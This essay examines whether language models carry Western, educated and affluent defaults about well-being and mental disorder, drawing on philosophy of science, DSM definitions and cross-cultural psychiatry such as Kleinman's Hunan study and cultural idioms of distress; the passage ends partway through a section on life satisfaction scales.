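# Western, educated and affluent defaults in language models' notions of well-being and mental disorder

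## Well-being and mental disorder as concepts that both describe and judge

Psychologists, doctors and governments use the concepts of well-being and mental disorder to describe how people are doing. A person has well-being when their life, or a stretch of it, goes well for them. A person has a mental disorder when something in their thinking, feeling or behavior counts as a health problem and not just as unhappiness, eccentricity or bad conduct. To apply either concept is also to judge people's lives or minds by a standard, and standards differ between cultures. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions about both concepts, and health and social researchers have begun to work with them. People can easily ask a model such questions without specifying whose standard they mean, but the answer will still rest on one. Critics suspect that it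 is the standard of Western, educated and affluent populations.

Findings such as "unemployment lowers well-being" and "12% of this district is depressed" depend on judgments as well as measurements. The researcher behind the first had to decide what well-being is, including whether a man has lost any if he feels cheerful most days but thinks his life has stalled. Even "unemployment" contains a judgment, since it covers only people who are out of work against their will, and someone must decide what that means. The researcher behind the second had to decide how much sadness, for how long and after what sort of event, makes a person ill. A stricter threshold might lower the figure to 7% without any change in how people in the district feel.

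### Thick concepts and mixed claims

The British philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts of this kind "thick" in his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Good, right and ought are thin concepts. Calling an act bad condemns it but conveys almost nothing else about it. Calling it selfish, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, also conveys that the person put themselves ahead of others. Williams held that thick concepts guide action and that whether they apply depends on what the world is like. Whether an act is cruel depends on what happened, and if it is cruel, someone usually has a reason to stop it.

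Many thick concepts belong to particular ways of life. People use "chaste" where they hold a certain sexual morality, and "noble" where they live by a certain code of honor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* recounts Williams's view that an anthropologist who wanted to predict what people would call chaste had at least to "grasp imaginatively" the point of the word. The philosopher John McDowell argued similarly that an outsider with no feel for the values behind a thick word could not work out from neutral features alone what it would cover next. R. M. Hare, an earlier Oxford philosopher, disagreed, holding that a speaker can always drop the evaluation and use the word neutrally, with scare quotes if necessary.

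If McDowell is right, and if his point about "chaste" also applies to "depressed", a visiting researcher cannot reduce a community's concept of depression to a checklist. She would have to understand what people there value and fear. If Hare is right, a checklist could be enough, provided it is the correct one for that community.

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, takes no side in that quarrel. She asks what happens when scientists build thick concepts into their hypotheses, and she calls the result a mixed claim. A hypothesis is mixed if and only if it meets two conditions:

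- it is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation;
- the definition of at least one of its variables rests on a value judgment about what that variable is, whether moral, prudential, political or aesthetic.

Most judgments in well-being research are prudential, meaning that they concern what is good for the person whose life it is. A scientist may make such a judgment openly, by choosing a measure because she thinks it captures well-being better than its rivals. She may also inherit one, as when a doctoral student hands out her laboratory's usual questionnaire and adopts the judgment of whoever founded the research program, perhaps without thinking about it.

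Both terms in "Unemployment lowers well-being" involve value judgments, so the claim is mixed. The 12% figure alone is not a mixed claim, because it doesn't relate two things. It becomes one when someone compares the district with its neighbor or attributes the figure to the factory's closure. Alexandrova also allows that measures can be mixed, as well as hypotheses.

### Three conceptions of well-being

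Psychologists work mainly with three conceptions of well-being, and Alexandrova treats the choice among them as a choice about what is good for people:

- pleasant feeling, meaning a favorable balance of positive over negative emotions, which researchers measure by asking people about their feelings at moments in their day;
- life satisfaction, a person's own judgment of how their life is going overall, which researchers collect as a rating;
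- flourishing, or good functioning, a set of strengths such as competence, close relations with others, achievement and a sense of meaning, each with its own self-report questions.

Alexandrova points out that a life satisfaction questionnaire cannot identify a habitual complainer who is in fact doing well, and that a measure of pleasant feeling cannot identify a tortured artist who is doing well, however warmly the artist endorses their life. The choice of measure can also reverse a finding that governments care about. Alexandrova's example is a 2010 article in which Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth promotes well-being would then depend on which of the two a government measures.

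There are other candidates besides these three. Many economists equate well-being with people getting what their choices show they prefer. Alexandrova also finds well-being understood as knowledge of God or as a meditative state, both outside the Western traditions and in some parts of them. No study can test every candidate, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

Ordinary usage gives little help in choosing a notion of well-being. In *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, a commentary on Alexandrova's 2017 book about the science of well-being, Hawkins (2019) notes that outside universities "well-being" often means the health of body and mind together, which is why her local bookstore shelves nutrition and yoga under that heading. She also imagines social workers who call an expectant mother well when she has enough money and people to turn to. Alexandrova holds that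 context determines which assessment a speaker means. Hawkins doubts that it does so reliably, and worries that people will slide from "she has money and support" to "her life is going well". Her doubt applies more strongly to a one-line question typed to a chatbot, which comes with hardly any context.

### What counts as a mental disorder

Mental disorder, at least, has an official definition. The American Psychiatric Association has included a general one in every edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) since 1980. Illinois State University's *DSM conceptualization of Mental Disorder* presents the older wording alongside that of the DSM-5 (2013), which defines a mental disorder as a syndrome involving a "clinically significant disturbance" in a person's cognition, emotion regulation or behavior. Under this definition, the disturbance reflects a dysfunction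 in the psychological, biological or developmental processes that underlie mental functioning, and it usually comes with significant distress or disability.

The definition also excludes a reaction to an ordinary stress or loss, such as a bereavement, that is "expectable or culturally approved". It excludes political, religious or sexual deviance, and conflicts between a person and society, unless the deviance or conflict comes from a dysfunction in the person. Vacca, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *Definitions of "Mental Disorder" from DSM-III to DSM-5*, compared all six definitions up to the current edition, the DSM-5-TR of 2022, and found an exclusion for expectable or culturally sanctioned responses in each one since the revised third edition.

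That exclusion matters for concerns about Western defaults because a clinician who follows it cannot tell whether a widow's behavior in her fourth month of mourning is a symptom until he knows what her community expects of widows. The general definition, though American, therefore requires local knowledge. A clinician who doesn't realize he lacks that knowledge will judge her by the mourning customs he grew up with.

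Other words in the definition leave room for judgment too. Vacca and colleagues list critics who object that the manual never explains what a dysfunction is, so disorder and dysfunction are each defined by the other. They also note that harm, in the form of distress and disability, was central to older definitions, while the DSM-5 describes it only as something that usually accompanies a disorder. Telles-Correia and colleagues, among the critics they discuss, warn that theories of dysfunction easily absorb moral and social values, and that without a requirement of harm, such a theory could turn a harmless difference into an illness.

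Two American scholars, Jerome Wakefield and Christopher Boorse, have given the best-known answers to how much of the concept of mental disorder is fact and how much is value. Wakefield argued in 1992 that a mental disorder is a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction is the failure of an internal mechanism to do what it evolved to do, which he considers a matter of biological fact. Whether the dysfunction is harmful depends on the standards of the person's society. A soldier's fear before an attack is not a disorder, because the mechanism is working, but panic in a safe room may be one.

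Boorse rejects the harm clause. *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (Boorse, 2024) restates and defends his account, in which a condition is pathological when some part of the organism functions at a level statistically below normal for the species, sex and age. In this account, health is the absence of pathology, and neither depends on anyone's values. To support this, he lists many diseases that do no noticeable harm to the people who have them. About one person in ten has a fungal infection of the foot at any time, and many of them are unaware of it, yet dermatologists call it a disease at every stage. Boorse and Wakefield have long disagreed, but Wakefield (2014) writes that both treat dysfunction as necessary for disorder and as something scientists can establish without value judgments.

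Wakefield and Boorse disagree about the case of homosexuality. *What is a mental disorder?* (Stein et al., 2021) uses it as the standard example of a variation that psychiatry wrongly treated as illness. It was a disorder in the first DSM and is absent from the fifth. Wakefield argues that requiring disorders to be harmful can make sense of the American Psychiatric Association's 1973 decision to drop it. On his account, psychiatrists could judge, as social values changed, that homosexuality did no harm, without settling any question about biological function. Boorse replies that the rest of medicine has no such requirement, and that if psychiatry needs one, it may not be a branch of medicine. The episode is awkward for anyone who wants a purely factual list of disorders, since a change in one society's values helped to change the list.

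Both accounts have trouble with the factual part. *What are Mental Disorders?* (Brinkmann, 2024) sets out three objections to Boorse by the philosopher Derek Bolton. First, some disorders, such as gum disease and depression, are common, so "below normal" does not identify them. Second, nobody has specified how far below normal counts as a disorder. Third, a statistical norm depends on the population used, and it is unclear which population should be the benchmark. In theory, Boorse can answer the third objection because his reference group is the whole species, divided by sex and age. In practice, psychologists have norms only for the people they have tested, who are an unrepresentative sample of the species.

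Brinkmann argues against Wakefield. He accepts that the amount of suffering that counts as pathological varies across periods and cultures, as Wakefield's theory allows, but he denies that anyone can separate an evolved mental mechanism from the culture in which a person grew up. Much of his case is against one school of evolutionary psychology, which treats the mind as a set of inherited modules, and a defender of Wakefield might drop the modules and keep the idea of function. Brinkmann also makes a simpler point that is harder to answer, which is that psychiatry has no validated biological markers, so clinicians identify disorders from what patients feel and do. Even if dysfunction is a plain fact, nobody can use a blood test to establish that 12% of a district has it.

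They can count symptoms, but Wakefield himself is a severe critic of that approach. He and the sociologist Allan Horwitz have argued that the usual criteria for depression include a great deal of ordinary sadness, such as sadness after a divorce, because they do not require that any mechanism has failed. If they are right, the 12% is probably too high even in the culture that produced the criteria.

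These theories also differ on how a diagnostician from another society can be wrong. According to Boorse, the diagnostician can only be wrong about the facts. Wakefield's theory allows a further error, since the diagnostician could identify a dysfunction correctly but misjudge whether it is harmful by applying the standards of their own society instead of the patient's.

### Imposition and inattention

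Alexandrova wants to keep mixed claims in science. She thinks they are worth having, and she names two dangers that come with them.

Imposition happens when scientists build into their research a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. One example is a proposal by Kahneman and other economists to measure a nation's well-being by the average balance of its citizens' positive and negative emotions. Citizens could fairly object that they also care about kindness, mutual trust or justice, which this measure leaves out.

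Inattention happens when scientists make a value judgment without noticing it, and so never state it. Alexandrova quotes an economist at the British Treasury who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" He treated the link between well-being and willingness to pay as true by definition, so he saw no need to defend it. When a finding that rests on such an unstated value judgment reaches the public, the judgment carries the authority of science even though science did not establish it.

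The two dangers can occur separately. A research team may state its conception of well-being openly and still apply it to people who reject it, or it may use a measure that suits its subjects without having considered which conception the measure assumes. A language model would combine the dangers if it presented one culture's idea of a good life as the definition of a good life. As a remedy, Alexandrova proposes three rules for making such values explicit and consulting the people they affect.

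In *Values in science*, the philosopher Uwe Peters (2020) doubts that mixed claims need special treatment. He raises four objections, some stronger than others.

Peters argues that scientists could settle their definitions before the research starts, so that the research itself would be free of values even though the definitions are not. Peters adds that it is a value judgment about what counts as science to insist that defining terms is part of it. Alexandrova had already given a reason to doubt that this would work. Value judgments come up throughout a project, for instance when a developmental psychologist has to decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. To settle them all beforehand, a team would have to know every question its data would raise.

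Peters also argues that these values are nothing new, since philosophers have long accepted that values help set a scientist's agenda, and defining well-being as life satisfaction just puts life satisfaction on the agenda. Peters may be classifying these values correctly, but choosing a topic does not usually involve renaming it. A scientist can study life satisfaction and report the results as such without misleading anyone, but reporting them as findings about well-being misleads readers, who take that word to cover everything that makes a life go well.

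Peters's two remaining objections rely on a method from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, which restates every mixed claim as a conditional, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then unemployment lowers it". Alexandrova fears that this would waste what scientists learn about values from their knowledge of facts, as when research on children in orphanages showed how much attachment matters to a child. Peters answers that whoever chooses the standard, whether philosophers or elected officials, would do the job badly if they ignored such knowledge. That seems a fair answer. He also argues that conditionals deal with both dangers, since a scientist who always states the "if" neither hides a value nor imposes it on anyone.

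Stating the assumption as an "if" works for inattention as long as the press release and the policy memo keep the "if" from the article. It is less convincing for imposition. Every study in a field could openly begin "if well-being is life satisfaction", and people who understand well-being differently would still have no research about what they care about. Peters recognizes this and replies that such a situation might be unjust without being a failure of objectivity. He may be right about the word "objectivity", but the people left out would still have the same complaint.

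Peters grants that scientists and those who report on science still often fail to make their definitions and value judgments explicit. He disagrees with Alexandrova about whether philosophy needs a new theory to deal with that failure.

### WEIRD samples and a model's default

Psychology's unstated values matter more because psychologists do not study a fair cross-section of humanity. Most of their research participants come from societies that Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Their paper, *The weirdest people in the world?*, reviewed comparative studies of perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning, self-concepts and several other subjects. It found substantial differences between populations, with WEIRD participants frequently at the extreme end of the range.

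Jia (2026) reports in *Global minds and local contexts* that the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett examined six leading journals for a 2008 article and found that 68% of the samples came from the United States. More than a decade later, other researchers found 67% in the same journals. The share from other English-speaking countries and Western Europe had grown, so the evidence had become, if anything, more Western.

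These figures show who took part in the studies, but not that the findings are false elsewhere. Some well-known differences between cultures are now in dispute. Jia cites recent work by Amir and Firestone that challenges the old claim that culture determines who falls for the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. Henrich and colleagues also do not list well-being or mental disorder among the subjects in their summary. Whether people differ as much about either subject as they do about fairness is a separate question with its own evidence.

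A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Engineers first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and its billions of internal numbers are adjusted to make the correct fragment more probable. Engineers then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and replies in ways that the raters or the company prefer. No one has to write down a definition of well-being or disorder during this process. Yet if a user asks whether a grieving neighbor is ill, or how good a stranger's life is, answering requires some standard for what counts as illness or a good life. The model's default is the conception of well-being or disorder that its answers reflect when the prompt names no culture or standard.

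The language of a prompt may shift a model's answer even when the prompt names no culture. Jia describes an experiment in which Lu, Song and Zhang questioned GPT, OpenAI's family of models, in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answers showed a more holistic style of thought, with more weight on context, and a more interdependent view of the self. The same model may therefore have different defaults for users who write in English and users who write in Chinese.

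## How distress and its classification vary across cultures

### The Hunan study and the category fallacy

In 1980 the American psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman began a study of 100 patients at a psychiatric clinic in Changsha, China. All had been diagnosed with neurasthenia, or weakness of the nerves, whose symptoms include fatigue, headaches, dizziness, poor sleep and irritability. Chinese psychiatrists often made this diagnosis, but American psychiatrists had just dropped it from their diagnostic manual in the third edition, the DSM-III. Kleinman interviewed the patients using DSM-III criteria and found that 87 of them met the criteria for depression.

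Few of the 87 patients diagnosed with major depression described themselves as depressed. According to *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”* (Dere, Sun and colleagues, 2013), 90% of them complained of headaches, 78% of insomnia and 73% of dizziness, but only 9% reported depressed mood. The last figure is puzzling at first, because the diagnosis requires either low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. Part of the explanation is probably that patients described a mainly bodily illness when they spoke freely, and the interviewers found the other symptoms by careful probing.

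Chinese doctors may have been overlooking depression, or Kleinman may have put an American label on a different illness. The treatment results gave some support to both views. The researchers judged that antidepressants substantially improved the symptoms of 70% of the patients with major depression, but far fewer patients felt that their social impairment had lessened.

Kleinman called the risk he had run the category fallacy, which is applying a diagnostic category made in one culture to another without showing that it is valid there. Kleinman (1987) asked whether the standard format of cross-cultural research produces this error. Researchers typically take a definition from one culture, translate the questions, train interviewers until they agree with each other, and count the people who qualify. The training makes the diagnosis reliable, meaning that two interviewers will diagnose the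 same patient the same way, but it does not make the diagnosis valid, because the patients they agree on may have no single illness in common. Kleinman wanted researchers to give validity as much attention as reliability, and to examine psychiatry's own categories as closely as they examined local beliefs.

The exercise in Changsha could also have been done in reverse. *Depression in the Planet's Largest Ethnic Group*, a review of the evidence on depression among Chinese people, points out that supporters of the Chinese classification could equally reclassify many cases of American major depression as neurasthenia. Counting how many patients fit the second label would not show which label was better. An imported category may still be valid, but the fallacy is to assume so without checking.

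### Bodily and psychological symptoms

The Hunan study helped popularize the idea that Chinese patients somatize distress (present it as bodily symptoms), while Western patients psychologize it (present it as a state of mind). Later comparisons of patients support a much narrower version of this idea.

Dere and colleagues summarize a study in which Parker and colleagues asked outpatients for their main complaint. Sixty percent of Malaysian Chinese patients named a bodily symptom, compared with 13% of Australians of European descent. But on a symptom checklist, both groups reported bodily and psychological symptoms. They differed in what they mentioned first, which depends partly on the type of clinic. Simon and colleagues studied 1,146 patients in 14 countries and found a similar balance of bodily and psychological symptoms everywhere. Patients were more likely to present bodily complaints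 at walk-in centers, where they had no regular doctor, than when they saw a physician who knew them.

Ryder and colleagues compared 175 outpatients in Changsha with 107 Euro-Canadian outpatients in Toronto. To guard against the category fallacy, they admitted patients with at least one core symptom of depression or neurasthenia in the American, international or Chinese classification. The Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms in interviews but not on a written questionnaire, and the gap in the open-ended interview shrank markedly once the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. The Canadians reported psychological symptoms more often, and this difference was more consistent. Dere and colleagues conclude that "Western psychologization" deserves as much study as Chinese somatization. They add that the word "somatization" implies that the psychological symptoms are the real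 illness.

Dere and colleagues reanalyzed the same interviews one symptom at a time. They compared patients who had similar overall scores and looked for symptoms that were more common in one group than those scores would predict. Depressed mood was one of them, and it was the Chinese patients who reported more of it. The Canadians reported more hopelessness. Some of the simple percentages also contradict the stereotype:

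| Symptom | Changsha | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood, mentioned unprompted | 56% | 49% |
| Hopelessness, mentioned unprompted | 1% | 8% |
| Weight gain, in the structured interview | 2% | 16% |
| Increased appetite, in the structured interview | 1% | 11% |
| Oversleeping, in the structured interview | 6% | 18% |

The difference in unprompted depressed mood was not statistically significant, but the other four differences were. Weight gain, increased appetite and oversleeping, all bodily symptoms, were more common in Toronto. Psychologically, the Canadians differed less in their sadness than in the conclusions they drew from it, such as that things would never improve. Anyone testing whether a language model reproduces cultural differences in depression would have to be this specific about symptoms.

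The two clinics were not perfectly matched, because the one in Toronto specialized in depression and took referrals, mostly from family doctors, while most patients in Changsha referred themselves to a clinic for "neurosis". All the patients lived in cities and had already reached psychiatric care. Dere and colleagues acknowledge that people in rural China, or patients seeing general practitioners, may be less willing to mention low mood.

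### Cultural concepts of distress

Earlier psychiatrists had a separate term, "culture-bound syndromes", for conditions that seemed to occur only in particular places. It implied that a few exotic conditions came from culture and that the rest of the manual did not. Partly in response to criticism, the DSM-5 replaced it in 2013 with cultural concepts of distress, which are a group's shared ways of experiencing, understanding and communicating suffering. Ioannou, Olsson and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching “highly sensitive person” as a cultural concept of distress*, describe the three types:

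- a cultural syndrome is a pattern of symptoms that a group recognizes as going together, whether or not it matches a psychiatric diagnosis;
- a cultural idiom of distress is a shared way of expressing suffering, which need not name an illness;
- a cultural explanation is a shared account of what causes the trouble and what it means.

People may use the same phrase, such as "it's my nerves", to name a condition, ask for sympathy or explain a bad week.

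*Ataque de nervios*, or "attack of nerves", is a syndrome well known in Puerto Rico. In *Ataque de nervios* (2023), Roche-Miranda, Subervi-Vázquez and Martinez describe an episode of intense upset, with trembling, uncontrollable screaming or crying and a sense of being out of control, often after family news such as a death. About 15% of Puerto Ricans have one in their lifetime. Only some ataques meet the criteria for a panic attack. Some people feel better afterwards and do not fear another, whereas fear of the next attack is typical of panic disorder.

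A psychiatrist who translated ataque as "panic disorder" would misdescribe many cases, but it would also be a mistake to dismiss an ataque as just a custom. Roche-Miranda and colleagues cite a study of 303 older Puerto Ricans in primary care on the US mainland. Of those who had ever had an ataque, 84% also met criteria for a psychiatric problem such as anxiety, low mood or substance use. An ataque can be a normal response to overwhelming stress in Puerto Rico and still be a reason to ask further questions.

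"Thinking too much" is found far more widely. *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* notes that the DSM-5 lists it under its Shona name from Zimbabwe, *kufungisisa*, as both an idiom of distress and a causal explanation. *Thinking too much*, a review by Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues (2015), found over 130 studies from many parts of the world, few of which had set out to study the phrase. The expression is not bound to one culture, yet it is not a criterion for depression.

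Randriamady, Sharma and colleagues (2025) came across a version of it in southwestern Madagascar, where there is about one psychiatrist for 1.8 million people. Their paper, *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)*, describes how they began with group discussions of people's problems before they turned to any questionnaire. Residents described three syndromes:

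- *fiasan-doha*, "head working", which resembles thinking too much and includes headaches, irritability and being easily startled;
- *alahelo maré*, "deep sadness";
- *jangobo maré*, "deeply missing someone", usually after the end of a romance.

Low mood and lack of motivation, which psychiatrists regard as the core of depression, appeared in all three syndromes. The second and third also included "speaking nonsense" and talking to oneself, which may be psychotic symptoms. A clinician using an American diagnostic manual would recognize symptoms in each syndrome but would find them grouped in unfamiliar ways.

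The team then adapted the PHQ-8, a widely used screening questionnaire whose eight questions follow the DSM criteria for depression. They replaced the local phrase for "unmotivated" because it could also mean lazy, bored or tired. Residents often took "overeating", which counts toward depression on the original form, as a sign of good health. Of the 809 people who answered the questionnaire, 8% reached the usual threshold for probable depression. Among the widowed, 40% did. The questions seemed to mean the same thing to people of different sexes, ethnic groups, ages and levels of schooling. But the team compared only people within the region and did not check the threshold against clinical interviews. Their results therefore do not show whether a rate of 8% there is equivalent to the same rate in Boston, or how many of the widowed were ill rather than mourning as their neighbors would expect.

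Western patients have cultural concepts of distress too. In the 1990s, the American psychologist Elaine Aron introduced the idea of the "highly sensitive person", someone born unusually receptive to stimulation. The idea has spread through self-help books and online communities, although its scientific standing is disputed. Ioannou and colleagues interviewed three patients in Gothenburg, Sweden, who had bipolar disorder and called themselves highly sensitive. The researchers used the DSM-5's Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of open questions about how patients understand their illness.

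One woman in her twenties belonged to a circle of highly sensitive people and attributed her hospital stay to overstimulation. She did not think she had a mental disorder, and she soon stopped coming to the clinic. A man in his fifties had done well on lithium for two decades, until he read a book about high sensitivity, stopped taking the drug and was hospitalized. He agreed to resume it after his psychiatrist presented it as a complement to his own plan for managing his sensitivity, and he had no further episodes for at least two years. The third patient accepted her diagnosis but preferred to tell other people that she was sensitive, because "bipolar" carried a stigma. Ioannou and colleagues classify the three uses of high sensitivity as a syndrome, an explanation and an idiom, and acknowledge that this classification may be arbitrary. Three selected patients cannot show how common such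 uses are, but their cases do show that a Swedish patient's account of an illness can be as cultural as a Malagasy villager's, and that a clinician who accepts such an account without question may leave a dangerous illness untreated.

### Haroz's review and the International Depression Symptom Scale

Standard questionnaires may leave out symptoms that Western researchers didn't think to include. One remedy is to collect descriptions of depression from around the world and write new questionnaires based on them. *How is depression experienced around the world?* (Haroz, Ritchey and colleagues, 2017) collected such descriptions in a systematic review of qualitative studies, in which people describe their experience in their own words. Participants in both Western and non-Western populations most often mentioned sadness, tiredness and poor sleep. They infrequently mentioned two of the official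 diagnostic criteria, problems with concentration and unusually agitated or slowed movement. Standard questionnaires leave out several of the common features because the DSM mentions them only as associated with depression.

The same research group then built a new depression scale, which Haroz, Bass and colleagues (2017) describe in *Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)*. They combined the symptoms that recurred across regions in the review with the questions that had performed best on an older scale in eight cultural settings. After experts commented and the team added further DSM-5 symptoms, the scale had 29 questions, to which researchers can add local ones.

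The team tested the new scale on 147 people attending two medical clinics in Yangon, Myanmar, and compared it with the PHQ-9, which is the PHQ-8 plus a question about suicidal thoughts. Each participant also saw a local psychiatrist and answered questions about difficulty with everyday tasks. The team wanted to know whether they could learn anything about people's lives from the new scale that they could not learn from the PHQ-9.

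Scores on the new scale and the PHQ-9 correlated strongly (0.78). Age, suicidal thoughts and the PHQ-9 together explained about 27% of the variation in people's difficulties. Adding the new scale raised this modestly, to 34%, and the PHQ-9 was then no longer a significant predictor. The two scales did about equally well at identifying people whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with a depressive disorder, but the psychiatrists used DSM criteria, which favored the PHQ-9.

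Haroz and colleagues suggest that the Western model of depression may be inadequate in this population. The scales' lengths could also explain the result, because the new scale is about three times as long and longer scales tend to be more precise, whatever they measure. A fairer test would compare it with a Western scale of similar length.

The team also asked 60 participants what some of the questions meant to them, and the questions about bodily symptoms worked poorly. Most people thought stomach pain meant a medical problem or came from spicy food, and only one connected it with stress. They attributed general aches to illness, overwork or cold weather, and pain or pressure in the heart to medical causes. Many of the participants were physically ill, which may be part of the reason.

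In *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups*, a review of research on South Asian communities in English-speaking countries, Rickford, Ramasawmy and colleagues (2026) report that a sinking heart can express sadness and despair in Urdu, and that in Punjabi it names a condition of both body and mind. A question about the heart that detects depression in a Punjabi speaker in London might therefore pick up heartburn instead when put to someone in Yangon. Even when a list contains only symptoms that are common worldwide, it is still necessary to ask local people what the words mean.

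### The universalist case

Universalists in psychiatry hold that depression is the same illness everywhere. They usually argue that biology causes the illness and culture shapes much of how it appears, so a headache in Changsha and a feeling of hopelessness in Toronto may be signs of the same condition. Kleinman asked whether this model exaggerates the role of biology, but the evidence for the model has grown since he wrote.

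The core symptoms of depression do recur. Rickford and colleagues found low mood in 12 of the 14 studies from which they could list South Asian participants' symptoms, more than any other symptom. It also appeared in all three Malagasy syndromes, and more than half of the patients in Changsha volunteered it. *Network analysis of the depressive symptom profiles in Asian patients* (2020), by Park, Jang and colleagues, examined 1,174 people with depression from ten Asian countries and territories. It mapped how strongly each symptom was associated with the others, on the theory that a well-connected symptom may help to set off the rest. The strongest connections were for persistent sadness, fatigue and loss of interest, which the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, lists as the most typical symptoms of depression.

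This last study is weaker support than it appears. Psychiatrists had already diagnosed every patient by the ICD-10, and the researchers recorded only the ten symptoms on its list. The study could not have found "thinking too much" to be central, because nobody asked about it. Park and colleagues cite two studies that also recorded symptoms outside the official list, one of 3,462 outpatients and one of 5,952 Han Chinese women. In both, the DSM symptoms were no more central than the others. This raises doubts about the DSM's list, but it does not support the view that cultures have different depressions, since the result was the same in both samples.

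Standard scales also work in many places. Randriamady and colleagues note that researchers have validated the PHQ-9 in ten countries of sub-Saharan Africa, and in Yangon a plain translation did as well as a scale designed for worldwide use. Such results show that a scale can find people who meet Western criteria, or that its questions are consistent with one another, but not whether the criteria omit something that matters locally.

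Evidence that treatments work across cultures is harder to explain away. Haroz and colleagues cite evidence that trained non-specialists can relieve depression and other common disorders, including trials with Congolese survivors of sexual violence and Burmese refugees in Thailand. If a therapy developed in one society relieves distress in another, the people it helps must have something in common, though not necessarily a single disease, because a treatment can relieve several conditions. The relief is still a good reason to offer the treatment. However, Wahid, Sarker and colleagues (2021) note in *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men* that researchers usually judge therapy by changes in Western-defined symptoms, which may not be the changes patients most wanted.

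Universalists are most persuasive when they warn of the harm done by missing a treatable illness. The review *Explanatory models of depression in sub-Saharan Africa* (Mayston, Frissa and colleagues, 2020) notes that depression goes undetected among people who attend health facilities. Rickford and colleagues report that Pakistani women in Britain consult their doctors more often than white women do but are less likely to receive treatment for depression. A doctor who believes that depression is a Western idea could leave such patients worse off than one who applies the DSM too freely.

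Even researchers who consider mental disorders universal need local concepts, at least to identify patients. In *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh*, Selim (2010) reports that hardly anyone in two villages knew *bishonnota*, the literal translation of "depression" that an earlier survey had used. When villagers heard a description of a depressed person, they recognized the condition as *chinta rog*, or "worry illness". They spoke first of bodily symptoms and mentioned sadness as the conversation went further.

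Wahid and colleagues found that 60 young men in a Dhaka slum usually described distress with the English word "tension". The word covered everything from worry that motivates a man to work to a state in which he can enjoy nothing and thinks of suicide. A health worker who listened only for *bishonnota*, the Bengali word for depression, would miss men in severe distress, and one who treated all tension as depression would send many men with ordinary worries to the clinic.

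### How depression replaced neurasthenia in China

Neurasthenia, the diagnosis that Kleinman found in Changsha, came from abroad, as did "tension" in Dhaka. *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia*, an essay on the Hunan study and its reception, traces the diagnosis to the American physician George Beard, who coined the term in 1869 for the exhaustion he saw in a rapidly industrializing society. It reached China in the early twentieth century, most likely through Japan. There it seemed to fit the idea of deficiency in traditional medicine, and after 1949 it also benefited from being a key category in Soviet psychiatry.

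A diagnosis of neurasthenia, or weak nerves, also protected people. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, Maoists regarded depression as a sign of wrong political thinking. As *Depression in the Planet's Largest Ethnic Group* explains, patients diagnosed with neurasthenia escaped both political denunciation and the stigma of insanity. By the 1980s it was the main diagnosis of as many as 80% of psychiatric outpatients in mainland China, and depression was correspondingly rare. A 1993 survey of 19,223 people in seven regions found only 16 who had ever had a mood disorder. At face value, depression was hundreds of times less common there than in the United States.

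Leading Chinese psychiatrists were by then abandoning the diagnosis of neurasthenia, partly because of the Hunan study. Kleinman had wanted to show what was distinctive about illness in China, but many of them read the results as proof that they had been misdiagnosing depression. They were also anxious to catch up with their foreign colleagues after three decades of isolation. Drug companies, which sold antidepressants but no drug for neurasthenia, promoted the diagnosis of depression. The national classification of the time still included neurasthenia, though it had adopted criteria for depression much like the international ones. In 1999 Kleinman suspected that the change had hardly spread beyond academic centers, and warned that underdiagnosis of depression might be the more pressing problem.

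Patients changed as well as doctors. Dere and colleagues studied patients who attended the same institution where Kleinman had worked, in 2002, and 56% mentioned depressed mood without prompting. Kleinman's figure was 9%, though the two are not strictly comparable because everyone in his study had a diagnosis of neurasthenia. The difference is still large, and Dere and colleagues conclude that the accepted way of presenting distress had changed within a generation.

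Chinese psychiatrists chose the category, and younger people and members of the growing middle class took it up to talk about their feelings. It would therefore be too simple to call this imposition in Alexandrova's sense, which requires that people have good reason to reject the view applied to them. Chinese internet users have also extended the category beyond its DSM meaning. From 2019, and especially during the Covid lockdowns, they wrote of "political depression", a hopelessness and exhaustion that they blamed on the state of public life. The activist known as Xiaoka, who helped to popularize the phrase, complained in 2022 that it had become a way to attract clicks.

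## How ideas of a good life vary across cultures, and what well-being scales miss

Like researchers who study depression, those who study well-being have to decide what to ask, and any list of questions favors some ideas of a good life over others. Gardiner, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *Happiness around the world* that almost all international studies of happiness use questions that Western researchers wrote.

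### What the common scales ask

In 1985, the American psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues published the Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with five statements. *The life satisfaction of intern nursing students and its relationship with flourishing*, which applied the scale to 315 interns, lists all five. In substance, they are that my life is close to my ideal, that its conditions are very good, that I am satisfied with it, that I have the important things I want, and that I would change almost nothing if I could start again. On this scale, a good life is one that the person living it approves of. None of the statements mentions other people, so neglecting one's parents lowers a person's score only if it bothers that person.

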